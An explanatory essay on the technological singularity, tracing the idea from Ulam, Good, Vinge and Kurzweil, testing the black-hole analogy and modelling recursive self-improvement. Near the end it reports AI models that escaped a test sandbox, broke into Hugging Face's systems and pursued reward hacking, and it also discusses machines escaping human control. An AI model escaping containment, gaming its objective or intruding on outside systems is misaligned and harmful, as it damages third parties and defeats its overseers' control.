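# The technological singularity and the scenario in which machine intelligence leaves humans behind

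## What the word "singularity" means and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over making further progress. Writers who use the term hold that human affairs as people know them could not continue past that point, and most add that nobody living before it can foresee what comes after. The greater intelligence might belong to a machine or to humans who had used technology to raise their own intelligence. In the darkest version, an unrestrained machine displaces humans. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to exceed the biological limits of body and mind, favour a rival version in which humans merge with the technology and become the superior intelligence.

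Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system about as capable as a skilled person across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means an intellect, whether in a machine or an enhanced human, that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all fields. AGI matters to the singularity mainly because many writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after it.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

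The word first appears in this connection in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs, as people know them, could not continue. The passage does not mention machines that think. Later writers often treat the sentence as von Neumann's own definition, but Ulam did not present it as a quotation, and his wording leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word.

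The idea of the thinking machine in this scenario came from the statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines makes a more intelligent one possible, and he concluded that human intelligence would be "left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

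People who quote Good sometimes leave out that proviso, as in the collection of his sayings on organism.earth, and this makes him sound more optimistic than he was. But he wasn't a pessimist, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems. He chose not to guess at the principles behind later machines, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

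Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, attached the word "singularity" to this kind of machine. In a 2001 interview, which appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, writing that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his concern was that novelists could no longer extrapolate to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress down.

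The comparison with a black hole has caused some confusion. An essay from the Long Now Foundation explains that in physics the singularity is the anomaly at the centre of a black hole, while the event horizon is the region where light disappears from view. Vinge's point about what people cannot see therefore fits the horizon better than the singularity. The word may also come from mathematics, where "essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of complex functions that Ulam and von Neumann would both have known. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a singularity in mathematics as a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics as a place where the rules profoundly change. He added that nothing has to become infinite, so the objection that no real quantity can grow without limit does not apply to his version, although it may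 apply to others.

His fullest statement was a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to an intelligence greater than human:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent.
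- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason to be confident that one would succeed. He called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", or IA, and contrasted it with trying to build a separate artificial mind.

Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", whichever route came first. Without it, he thought, technology would bring a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed. He suspected that von Neumann had been thinking only of ordinary progress at great speed. Vinge's condition excludes a good deal of what journalists now call a singularity. Cheap energy, a cure for ageing or a doubling of economic growth would not qualify if human minds were still producing the advances. Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind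 would be like a human one but run much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might not reach any human insight even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the Singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life is irreversibly transformed. This definition is based on the pace of change rather than, as in Vinge's, on who or what is doing the thinking, though Kurzweil also predicted superhuman intelligence. In a Q&A about the book, he expected nonbiological intelligence to match human intelligence within a quarter century and then "soar past it", resulting in an "intimate merger" of people and their technology.

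### Three claims under one name

By 2007 the word covered several ideas, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing them into "Singularity paste". In an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded, he distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge the future by the change they have experienced will underestimate what is coming. Its strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that forecasters can use them to predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

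Yudkowsky attributed the event horizon school to Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a technology that improves on those brains will create a future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least that smart, so the future after such a mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable.

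Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. In this view, intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. In the strong version of the claim, the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

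The core claims support one another. If technology speeds up its own development, it will improve on human minds sooner than intuition suggests. Better minds would then make better technology, which is a reason to expect further acceleration. Minds beyond any human's are also a reason to expect a world unlike this one.

The strong claims, however, conflict with one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If the future beyond that arrival is absolutely unpredictable, the forecast is unjustified. If an intelligence explosion takes place, progress will be much faster than forecast, because minds running at the speed of transistors will be doing the research. The claim of an intelligence explosion also conflicts with the claim of absolute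 unpredictability, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Anyone who says that AI will keep improving until it becomes superintelligent has already predicted something about the future beyond smarter-than-human AI.

Individual writers do not fit neatly into these schools. Vinge's 1993 paper contains all three core ideas. He based his date for the singularity on the trend in computer hardware, expected new minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, and held that existing models would fail once this began. These ideas were consistent because he used the hardware trend only to estimate when the singularity would happen, not to predict what would follow.

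### Machines or enhanced humans

Amnon Eden, of the London think tank Sapience Project, encountered the same confusion when he organised conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010. He found that accounts disagreed on basic matters, including whether it was an event or a period and whether the superior minds would be machines or people. For a time he doubted that the notion was coherent. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that careful accounts share three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is the growth of some quantity at a rising rate. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history after which earlier understanding fails.

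Ulam's report contains acceleration and discontinuity but no superintelligence, so it doesn't meet Eden's criteria for a technological singularity, even though Eden traces the term to it. The criteria also exclude the view of the physicist Eric Chaisson. In Eden's summary, Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects minds beyond the human but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the appearance of such minds would matter no more than the emergence of earlier complex systems. Acceleration is the loosest of Eden's components. Good applied it to intelligence and Kurzweil to the computation that a fixed sum of money buys, while other authors apply it to economic output or to the flow of energy through a system, so two writers can agree that "progress is accelerating" while referring to unrelated measurements.

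Eden then divided singularity scenarios into two kinds. In the first, artificial superintelligence, the superior minds are machines, and accounts are often dystopian. In the second, posthuman superintelligence, they are people who have merged their biology with technology, and accounts are usually utopian. Eden blamed much of the confusion in public debate on the use of one word for both a grave threat to human existence and humanity's greatest triumph.

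The division is useful for describing who ends up with the greater intelligence, but not for judging whether the outcome is good. Vinge had already seen a danger in enhancing humans, and one of his reviewers warned him that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Some scenarios also fit neither category clearly, such as a network that becomes superintelligent together with its users. Vinge kept both possibilities open in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), which defined the singularity in terms of technology with which people could "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

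### Four ways of being left behind

Good's phrase "left far behind" referred only to intelligence. Writers on the singularity have since used it and similar phrases to describe several different fates for humanity.

People are outthought when something else reasons better than they do. This has already happened in single fields such as chess, which people still play even though computers are far better at it than any person.

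Automation could put people out of work well before any superintelligence exists. Vinge listed this among the signs that the singularity was approaching. He wrote that automation would replace higher and higher level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity".

In 1951, Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Vinge thought that Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence of his own argument. In his view, people could no more expect to use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can expect to use people as one.

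Vinge thought extinction, the last of the four, was possible, but he was not sure it was the worst possibility. He also imagined human-equivalent minds doing menial work inside larger minds, some working with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of his day in a mental hospital.

Displacement here means the loss of work, power or life to machine intelligence. Extinction brings the other losses with it, but otherwise one can happen without the others. A population could lose its jobs and keep its vote and its property, for example. People can also be outthought without being displaced, as in Good's proviso, which describes people who stay in charge of a machine that outthinks them. An argument that machines will outthink people therefore needs further premises to show that people will be displaced, for instance that the machines will act on aims of their own, or that the machines'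 owners will have no use for anybody else.

### The dates once forecast

Good considered it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, though that alone doesn't prove his estimate wrong.

Vinge made two forecasts in the same paper. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, meaning by 2023, but it was not. Because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, that wider window has about four years left.

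Kurzweil expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, a forecast that the publisher of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, traces to his earlier books. He set the date for the Singularity itself, which he described as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, as 2045.

Some people now believe the singularity has begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", though he described the change as one exponential curve with no single tipping point. Vinge had allowed for such disagreement in his 2005 talk. He said a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, but a soft takeoff would last years, and people might never agree on when it began or ended. Altman's remark fits Kurzweil's definition, under which a period of very rapid change can begin before anyone has built a superior mind. Vinge's definition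 requires a mind that surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and no developer has yet demonstrated one.

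## The event horizon: what could not be predicted, and what could

The event horizon thesis is that people cannot predict what happens once an intelligence greater than theirs exists. It takes its name from the physics of black holes, where a horizon hides events from everyone outside it. The comparison between black holes and history holds in some respects but fails in others that matter to the argument.

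### Horizon and singularity in physics

A black hole is a region of space and time from which nothing, not even light, can escape, and its event horizon is the boundary of that region. A flash of light that starts just outside the horizon can still reach the rest of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes the horizon as the surface formed by the points of no return. For a black hole without spin or electric charge, the horizon lies at a radius of 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the black hole and c the speed of light. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would have a horizon about three kilometres from its centre. Wolfgang Rindler named the event horizon in the 1950s, according to the encyclopedia article *Black Holes*.

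In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is distinct from an event horizon. Roughly speaking, a spacetime has a singularity if it contains a path that stops after a finite time and cannot continue. Physicists have not settled on an exact definition, partly because a breakdown in the geometry of space and time has no location within space and time. Inside a black hole, a traveller cannot avoid the singularity because it lies in the future on every path.

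In Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder pointed out that a black hole is defined by its horizon. Many physicists expect that a quantum theory of gravity will eliminate the singularity, but an object with a horizon and no singularity would still be a black hole.

A woman who fell through the horizon would notice nothing special as she crossed it. She could not find the horizon by measuring her surroundings, because its position today depends on what falls into the black hole later. If she sent out a flash at every tick of her watch, distant observers would receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals. To them, she would seem to slow down and freeze just short of the horizon, and they would never see her cross it.

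These observers can still learn some things about the black hole. According to the no-hair theorems, the mass, spin and electric charge of a black hole that has settled down describe it completely. Astronomers can estimate such quantities from a distance. They have detected gravitational waves from pairs of merging black holes, and in 2019 and 2022 they published images of two very large ones, in which the size of the dark central region helps indicate the mass. But no outside observer can recover the details of what fell in, because black holes with the same mass, spin and charge would look identical whatever they formed from.

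### Where the comparison with history fails

Hossenfelder was objecting to the common claim that people cannot see beyond the technological singularity just as they cannot see beyond a black hole's event horizon. She said that predictability does not break down at the horizon. The equations that describe the outside also describe the inside, at least until the black hole's singularity, so a physicist can work out what would happen to the falling woman even though no message from her could get out. Being unable to see something is therefore different from being unable to predict it, and the event horizon thesis is about prediction.

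In the classical theory, prediction does fail at the singularity itself. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quoted Stephen Hawking saying this, and Vinge's 1983 image also referred to the centre of the black hole. The usual metaphor thus combines the horizon, which blocks the view and marks the point of no return, with the singularity, where existing models fail.

A horizon in physics also blocks signals to every outside observer, however intelligent, whereas Vinge's barrier comes from a gap in intelligence and so should be further away for a more intelligent predictor. Brand imagined society dividing in this way, with some people following each new technology over the horizon while others fell behind and lost sight of it. People can also learn what the future holds by waiting, if they survive, but an observer who stayed outside a black hole would never see inside it.

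Kurzweil defended a weaker comparison. The writer Kevin Kelly had criticised his use of exponential curves, which are smooth and have no special point on them. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the metaphor referred to the horizon, not to a point of infinity, and that seeing past the horizon was difficult but not impossible. He based the second claim partly on Hawking radiation, a faint glow that may carry coded information about a black hole's interior, though he acknowledged that this was controversial. His better argument, which doesn't depend on Hawking radiation, was that physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one, and people might do the same for a future they cannot yet observe.

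In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10^42 calculations per second, and the whole universe about 10^90. These figures are speculative, and he mentioned theories that would allow 10^120. But if physics imposes such a limit, it applies to a superhuman mind whatever that mind chooses to do. A forecaster who knew the limit would know something about the far side of the singularity, much as an astronomer can know the mass of a black hole without seeing inside it.

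The essential singularity in mathematics is a closer parallel to the thesis than a black hole is. Hossenfelder illustrated the term, which appears in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, with the function e^(−1/x). A curve can be defined to equal zero for every x up to 0 and e^(−1/x) after that. At x = 0, its height, its slope and every higher rate of change are exactly zero. A forecaster who knew all of these values, and every earlier point on the curve, would predict a flat line for ever. The real curve stays close to that line at first, reaching only about 0.00005 at x = 0.1, and then climbs to 0.37 at x = 1.

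Hossenfelder thought von Neumann probably had this kind of breakdown in mind. She saw no reason to expect the laws of nature to become unpredictable in the coming decades, but she accepted that prediction might become impossible in practice. She asked how anyone could predict what an artificial intelligence will do without already having something more powerful.

### The argument and the science-fiction writers' wall

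Hossenfelder's question contains the main argument for the event horizon thesis. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Once superhuman minds exist, their choices will largely determine what happens.
2. Nobody can predict the choices of a mind without being at least as good a mind.
3. Human minds are not as good as superhuman ones.
4. Therefore people cannot predict what happens once superhuman minds exist.

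In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that the "creative impetus" would no longer come from people, so the future would be "in some sense unknowable".

Vinge had met the problem as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to extrapolate carefully from known science, and he reported in his 1993 paper that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future".

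In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, Vinge called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it, and he described how writers work around this problem. They can invent a disaster that returns civilization to a lower level of technology, or keep the superhuman minds offstage. In two of his own novels, he restricted progress with what he called the Zones. The SF Encyclopedia adds an earlier example, his *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters spend the crucial period in suspended animation. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, characters who have kept their essential humanity watch the great changes from outside.

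The wall is weaker evidence for the thesis than it first appears. A novelist needs motives, conversations, a sequence of events and characters whom human readers can follow. Vinge acknowledged this when he remarked that neither he nor his audience was posthuman. A forecaster might still be able to predict whether anybody will be alive in a future that a novelist could not portray.

One could resist the argument by denying that superhuman minds would determine events. People might keep such minds as tools, or physical limits might matter more than anyone's choices. Most of the dispute, however, is about whether prediction requires an equal mind. Vinge supported this premise by saying that the new era would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, suggested that a creature a thousand times less intelligent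 than a person would be a lizard or perhaps an insect, though they warned that putting numbers on intelligence is misleading.

A lizard presumably has no idea what people will do next, but a dog can predict some of its owner's behaviour, even though the owner's mind is much better than its own. The dog learns regularities in the results and ignores how the owner brings them about. It often knows when its owner will come home and feed it, for example, without understanding what the owner does all day. It will be wrong on the evening when the owner takes it to the vet instead.

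### Predicting the winner without predicting a move

In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of the thesis with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move.

This is nearly right for individual moves. A weak player can predict a move that the rules force, or an obvious recapture. But anyone who could predict every move could play those moves and be as strong as the machine.

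The result of the game is much easier to predict. Serious chess players have ratings that rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse, and the Elo formula converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

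For players with equal ratings, D is 0 and E is 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should collect roughly 99 points from a hundred games. A spectator who barely knows the rules can look up the ratings and name the likely winner, because the formula doesn't depend on the spectator's own playing strength.

As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player finds the stronger one's moves harder to predict, but the result becomes more certain. Prediction therefore doesn't always require an equal mind, although predicting moves nearly does. LessWrong's entry on the event horizon thesis similarly notes that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would have to be one, but that this doesn't rule out every prediction. If people know what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, they can expect it to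 succeed without knowing how.

The spectator's forecast depends on an assumption about the stronger player's goal as well as on the ratings. Suppose a grandmaster is playing a child and wants the child to win. The gap in strength is unchanged, but the grandmaster's expected score is close to 0. A spectator who doesn't know whether the grandmaster wants to win or lose cannot forecast the result. Greater skill makes a player more likely to get what they want, but a spectator can't infer from it what their goal is.

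Hossenfelder similarly suggested that a lack of intelligence makes behaviour harder to predict. A competent driver who wants to reach the airport will probably get there, but it is harder to predict where an incompetent one will end up.

Outcomes are easier to predict in chess than they would be with a superintelligence. Chess ratings summarise many past games, but no superintelligence has a record of contests with humanity. Chess also has only three possible results, so a spectator who knows the player's goal has little left to find out about the outcome. Knowing a superintelligence's goal would leave much more unknown in the wider world. If a superhuman investor wanted to make as much money as possible, a forecaster could expect it to become very rich. The forecaster could not say which industries it would ruin along the way, though this would matter to the people who work in them.

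### Detail, outcome and control

An event can be unpredictable in detail, meaning that nobody can say by what steps it will happen, or in outcome, meaning that nobody can say how it will end. Whether anybody can control it is a separate question, though people sometimes conclude that nobody could stop a superintelligence because nobody could say what it would do.

Almost nobody can predict a chess computer's moves, but almost everybody can predict that it will beat them, and its owner can switch it off at any moment. Forecasters can often predict a day ahead where a hurricane will reach land, but they cannot divert it. A casino cannot predict where the roulette ball will land, but it controls the game well enough to profit because it sets the odds and can close the table.

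Vinge described the singularity as both a great unknown and a runaway "beyond any hope of control", but he argued separately for the loss of control. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way out over a period of years. Vinge was therefore predicting the outcome of a contest with a faster mind, though he could not say how the escape would happen. His prediction also relies on knowing the prisoners' goal, since prisoners who did not want to leave might stay.

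Whether the future is unknown or unknowable also affects how people can prepare for it. Brand observed in 1999 that people had begun to treat the time beyond the imagined horizon as "not just unknown, but unknowable". Haste then becomes a virtue, he wrote, and behaviour that might once have seemed reckless passes for decisiveness. People who don't know what is coming can still prepare for several possibilities and insure against the worst, but if the future were strictly unknowable, they would have no reason to prefer one precaution to another.

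### Forecasting ruin in an unknowable future

Some writers call the future unknowable but also describe it as terrible. Vinge did both in one paper, writing that the posthuman era could be "pretty bad" and that humans might die out. This looks inconsistent, because people cannot know that the singularity will kill them if what follows it is unknowable.

Vinge avoided part of the difficulty because he called extinction possible without saying it was likely. Someone who has no idea what is in a closed box can consistently say that it may contain a snake, because ruling the snake out would take knowledge. They can also say that it may be full of money, and their ignorance gives them no reason to think either is probable. Veitas and Weinbaum were similarly even-handed. They expected the process to match neither the utopian nor the dystopian scenarios that people project, but they thought its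 general direction, in which intelligence escapes the limits of biology, could be studied.

A pessimist who wants to say that ruin is likely needs a stronger reply, and can reason like the chess spectator, who predicts the outcome without predicting the moves. Humans survive only within a narrow range of conditions, with breathable air, enough food and moderate temperatures. If a superintelligence had the power to remake its surroundings and pursued an aim that took no account of those conditions, most ways of pursuing it would deprive people of something they need. The forecaster does not have to know which way it would choose.

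This reply fits what Eden found in the literature. He reported that nearly all careful accounts of the danger attribute it to machines that are indifferent to people, and dismiss the malevolent robots in films as fantasy. Predicting indifference is easier to defend than predicting malevolence, because it assumes less about a mind that nobody has met.

It is still an assumption about goals, however, and the pessimist cannot combine it with absolute unpredictability. The pessimist needs a reason to think that the machine's aims would not include human welfare, and perhaps also that agents with very different aims would all want resources and power. If those assumptions are sound, people can foresee the most important fact about the world after superintelligence, and the strong event horizon thesis is false. A consistent pessimist should say that the future will be unpredictable in detail but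 fairly predictable in outcome. An optimist who expects a superintelligence to make human life wonderful must make a similar claim and also explain why the machine would want that.

### Announcements that the threshold is already behind us

Altman opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that things were so far much less weird than it seemed they should be. According to The Indian Express, he also forecast in the essay that AI systems would produce novel scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027.

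This makes little sense if the event horizon is a barrier to prediction, because nobody beyond it should be issuing timetables. The forecast for 2026 has turned out reasonably well. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. One loosely worded forecast about the following year is weak evidence, but it suggests that people in mid-2025 could still predict some way ahead.

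Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is the start of Good's intelligence explosion, not Vinge's barrier. Shivam pointed out in *AI singularity explained* (2026) that Altman's own claim was more cautious. Altman described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that drives such an explosion, and said this was not the same as a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy.

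Altman may also have meant that there was no way back. This is closer to the meaning of an event horizon in physics, but the claim is hard to support. Nobody can locate an event horizon by examining its surroundings, because its position depends on what happens later. Similarly, anyone who said in 2025 that humanity had passed a point of no return was predicting that no later war, law or technical failure would change the course of events. Altman was also confident that the course was good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the essay was an attempt to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not.

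Altman went further when he said on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July 2026, that people are now in the singularity. He expected the change to be "hugely positive" for the world. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) again treated the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but the exponential curve Altman described fits Kurzweil's definition better. Altman added that the curve could still "go one way or another". On his account, people inside the singularity can have a fair idea of how it will end and can still influence it, whereas Vinge's singularity would leave them unable to do either.

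Other technology leaders used the word differently. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July 2026, with a link but no definition, which leaves little to test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". In Shivam's account, Hassabis regarded the current progress of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal for the singularity. He was therefore predicting that it is still to come, which contradicts Musk's claim that we are already in it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had made a different claim in March, that AGI had effectively been achieved.

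Shivam collected several researchers' comments to Business Insider about Altman's podcast remark. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to Altman's own recent statement that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell concluded that neither he nor Altman really believed that AI had reached the threshold. This is a good answer if the singularity means an intelligence explosion, which needs AI to do the research, but not if it only means that progress has become very fast. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville rejected that second usage: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

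The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He also compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where people may be unable to tell when they cross the horizon. This is sound physics, and a blog post called *The event horizon is near* adds that the horizon always appears to be further down to an observer falling in. If Bostrom is right, people can't tell which side of the horizon they are on from Altman's impression that life is less weird than expected. Self-improvement is easier to check, as Shivam noted, because a system either is designing its successor without human direction or is not.

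James Barrat, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, was the only one of the researchers and authors in Shivam's account who agreed with Altman. He thought AI had already "slipped from our control", and pointed to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed days before the podcast came out. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, they had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

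The models' method was hard to foresee because they exploited a flaw that nobody had known about. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker over several days. Their aim was easier to foresee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune that this was reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend, and that the model never departed from its objective of maximising its score. Someone who knew the objective and the models' abilities might have predicted an attempt to get round the test, much as the chess spectator predicts a win. The break-in was a failure of control, but it does not show that outcomes have become impossible to predict.

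Others clearly think control is still possible. In the same fortnight, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow development of the most advanced AI. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, who also answered Altman, argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the humans who set their objectives. If that remains true, forecasters can start with the objectives developers choose. But OpenAI chose the objective for its own test and still did not prevent the break-in.

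## Whether machine intelligence would run away from ours

Good predicted that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind", but a machine could be smarter than its designers by only a little. The gap becomes wide if the machine uses its advantage to design a better machine, the better machine does the same, and the gains do not shrink with each round. People argued about this loop for decades with almost no data, but since 2025 AI companies and outside researchers have begun to measure parts of it.

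### The argument, premise by premise

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

That conclusion needs more support than he gave it, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied some in *The Singularity* (2010). If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, its design is a human design. Because the machine can improve on any human design, it can improve on its own. This shows that one improvement is possible, but not that another will follow or be as large.

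Chalmers therefore set out a longer argument. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
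4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers was also cautious about time, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

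Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, in that its parts follow laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. A critic could answer that the brain is more than a machine, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Arguing that machines can't be conscious would not help, because Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone.

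Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first build AI. Some methods are hard to extend. Parents cannot have cleverer babies just by getting better at reproduction, and a more accurate simulation of a brain is still a simulation of the same brain. But if engineers build AI by machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading systems of 2026 all come from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept now than it was in 2010. A critic would have to argue that human intelligence is at or near a limit, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there.

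Chalmers argued by induction for the third premise, the step where the intelligence explosion occurs. If each system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed ratio, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. With a gain of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The argument relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

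If the thesis fails, the loop can run for ever and produce very little improvement. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good predicted, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

### A model of the loop

A simple equation shows how much depends on proportionality. Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, with the starting level set at 1, and let it grow at the rate

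dI/dt = c × I^p

The constant c sets the pace at the start. The exponent p sets how strongly current intelligence speeds up further improvement. If p = 1, doubling intelligence doubles the progress per year. If p = 0.5, quadrupling it only doubles the progress. The table gives I for c = 0.5 a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
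| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The values come from solving the equation. For p = 1, the solution is I = e^(ct), which gives e², or about 7.4, after four years. For any other p, it is I^(1−p) = 1 + (1−p)ct. With p = 0.5, the square root of I rises by 0.25 a year and reaches 2 after four years, so I is 4. With p = 1.5, 1 divided by the square root of I falls by 0.25 a year and reaches zero after four years, when I becomes infinite.

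Machines keep improving in all three columns, but the time they take to double in intelligence changes with p. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, about 1.7 years for the first and 2.3 for the second. With p = 1, every doubling takes 1.4 years. With p = 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last. The first three take 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 years, and infinitely many fit into four years.

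Only the last case is a singularity in the mathematical sense. An exponential curve is finite at every date, and it has no "knee" where slow growth becomes fast. On a ten-year graph the curve seems to bend near the end, and on a twenty-year graph the bend seems to come near the end of the twenty years. The bend's position depends on how the axes are drawn, so nobody can locate the singularity by looking for a bend.

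With any p above 1, I eventually becomes infinite, but this can take a long time. With p = 1.1 and the same c, I becomes infinite in year 20. After four years I is 9.3, compared with 7.4 for the exponential, and with noisy measurements the two would be hard to tell apart.

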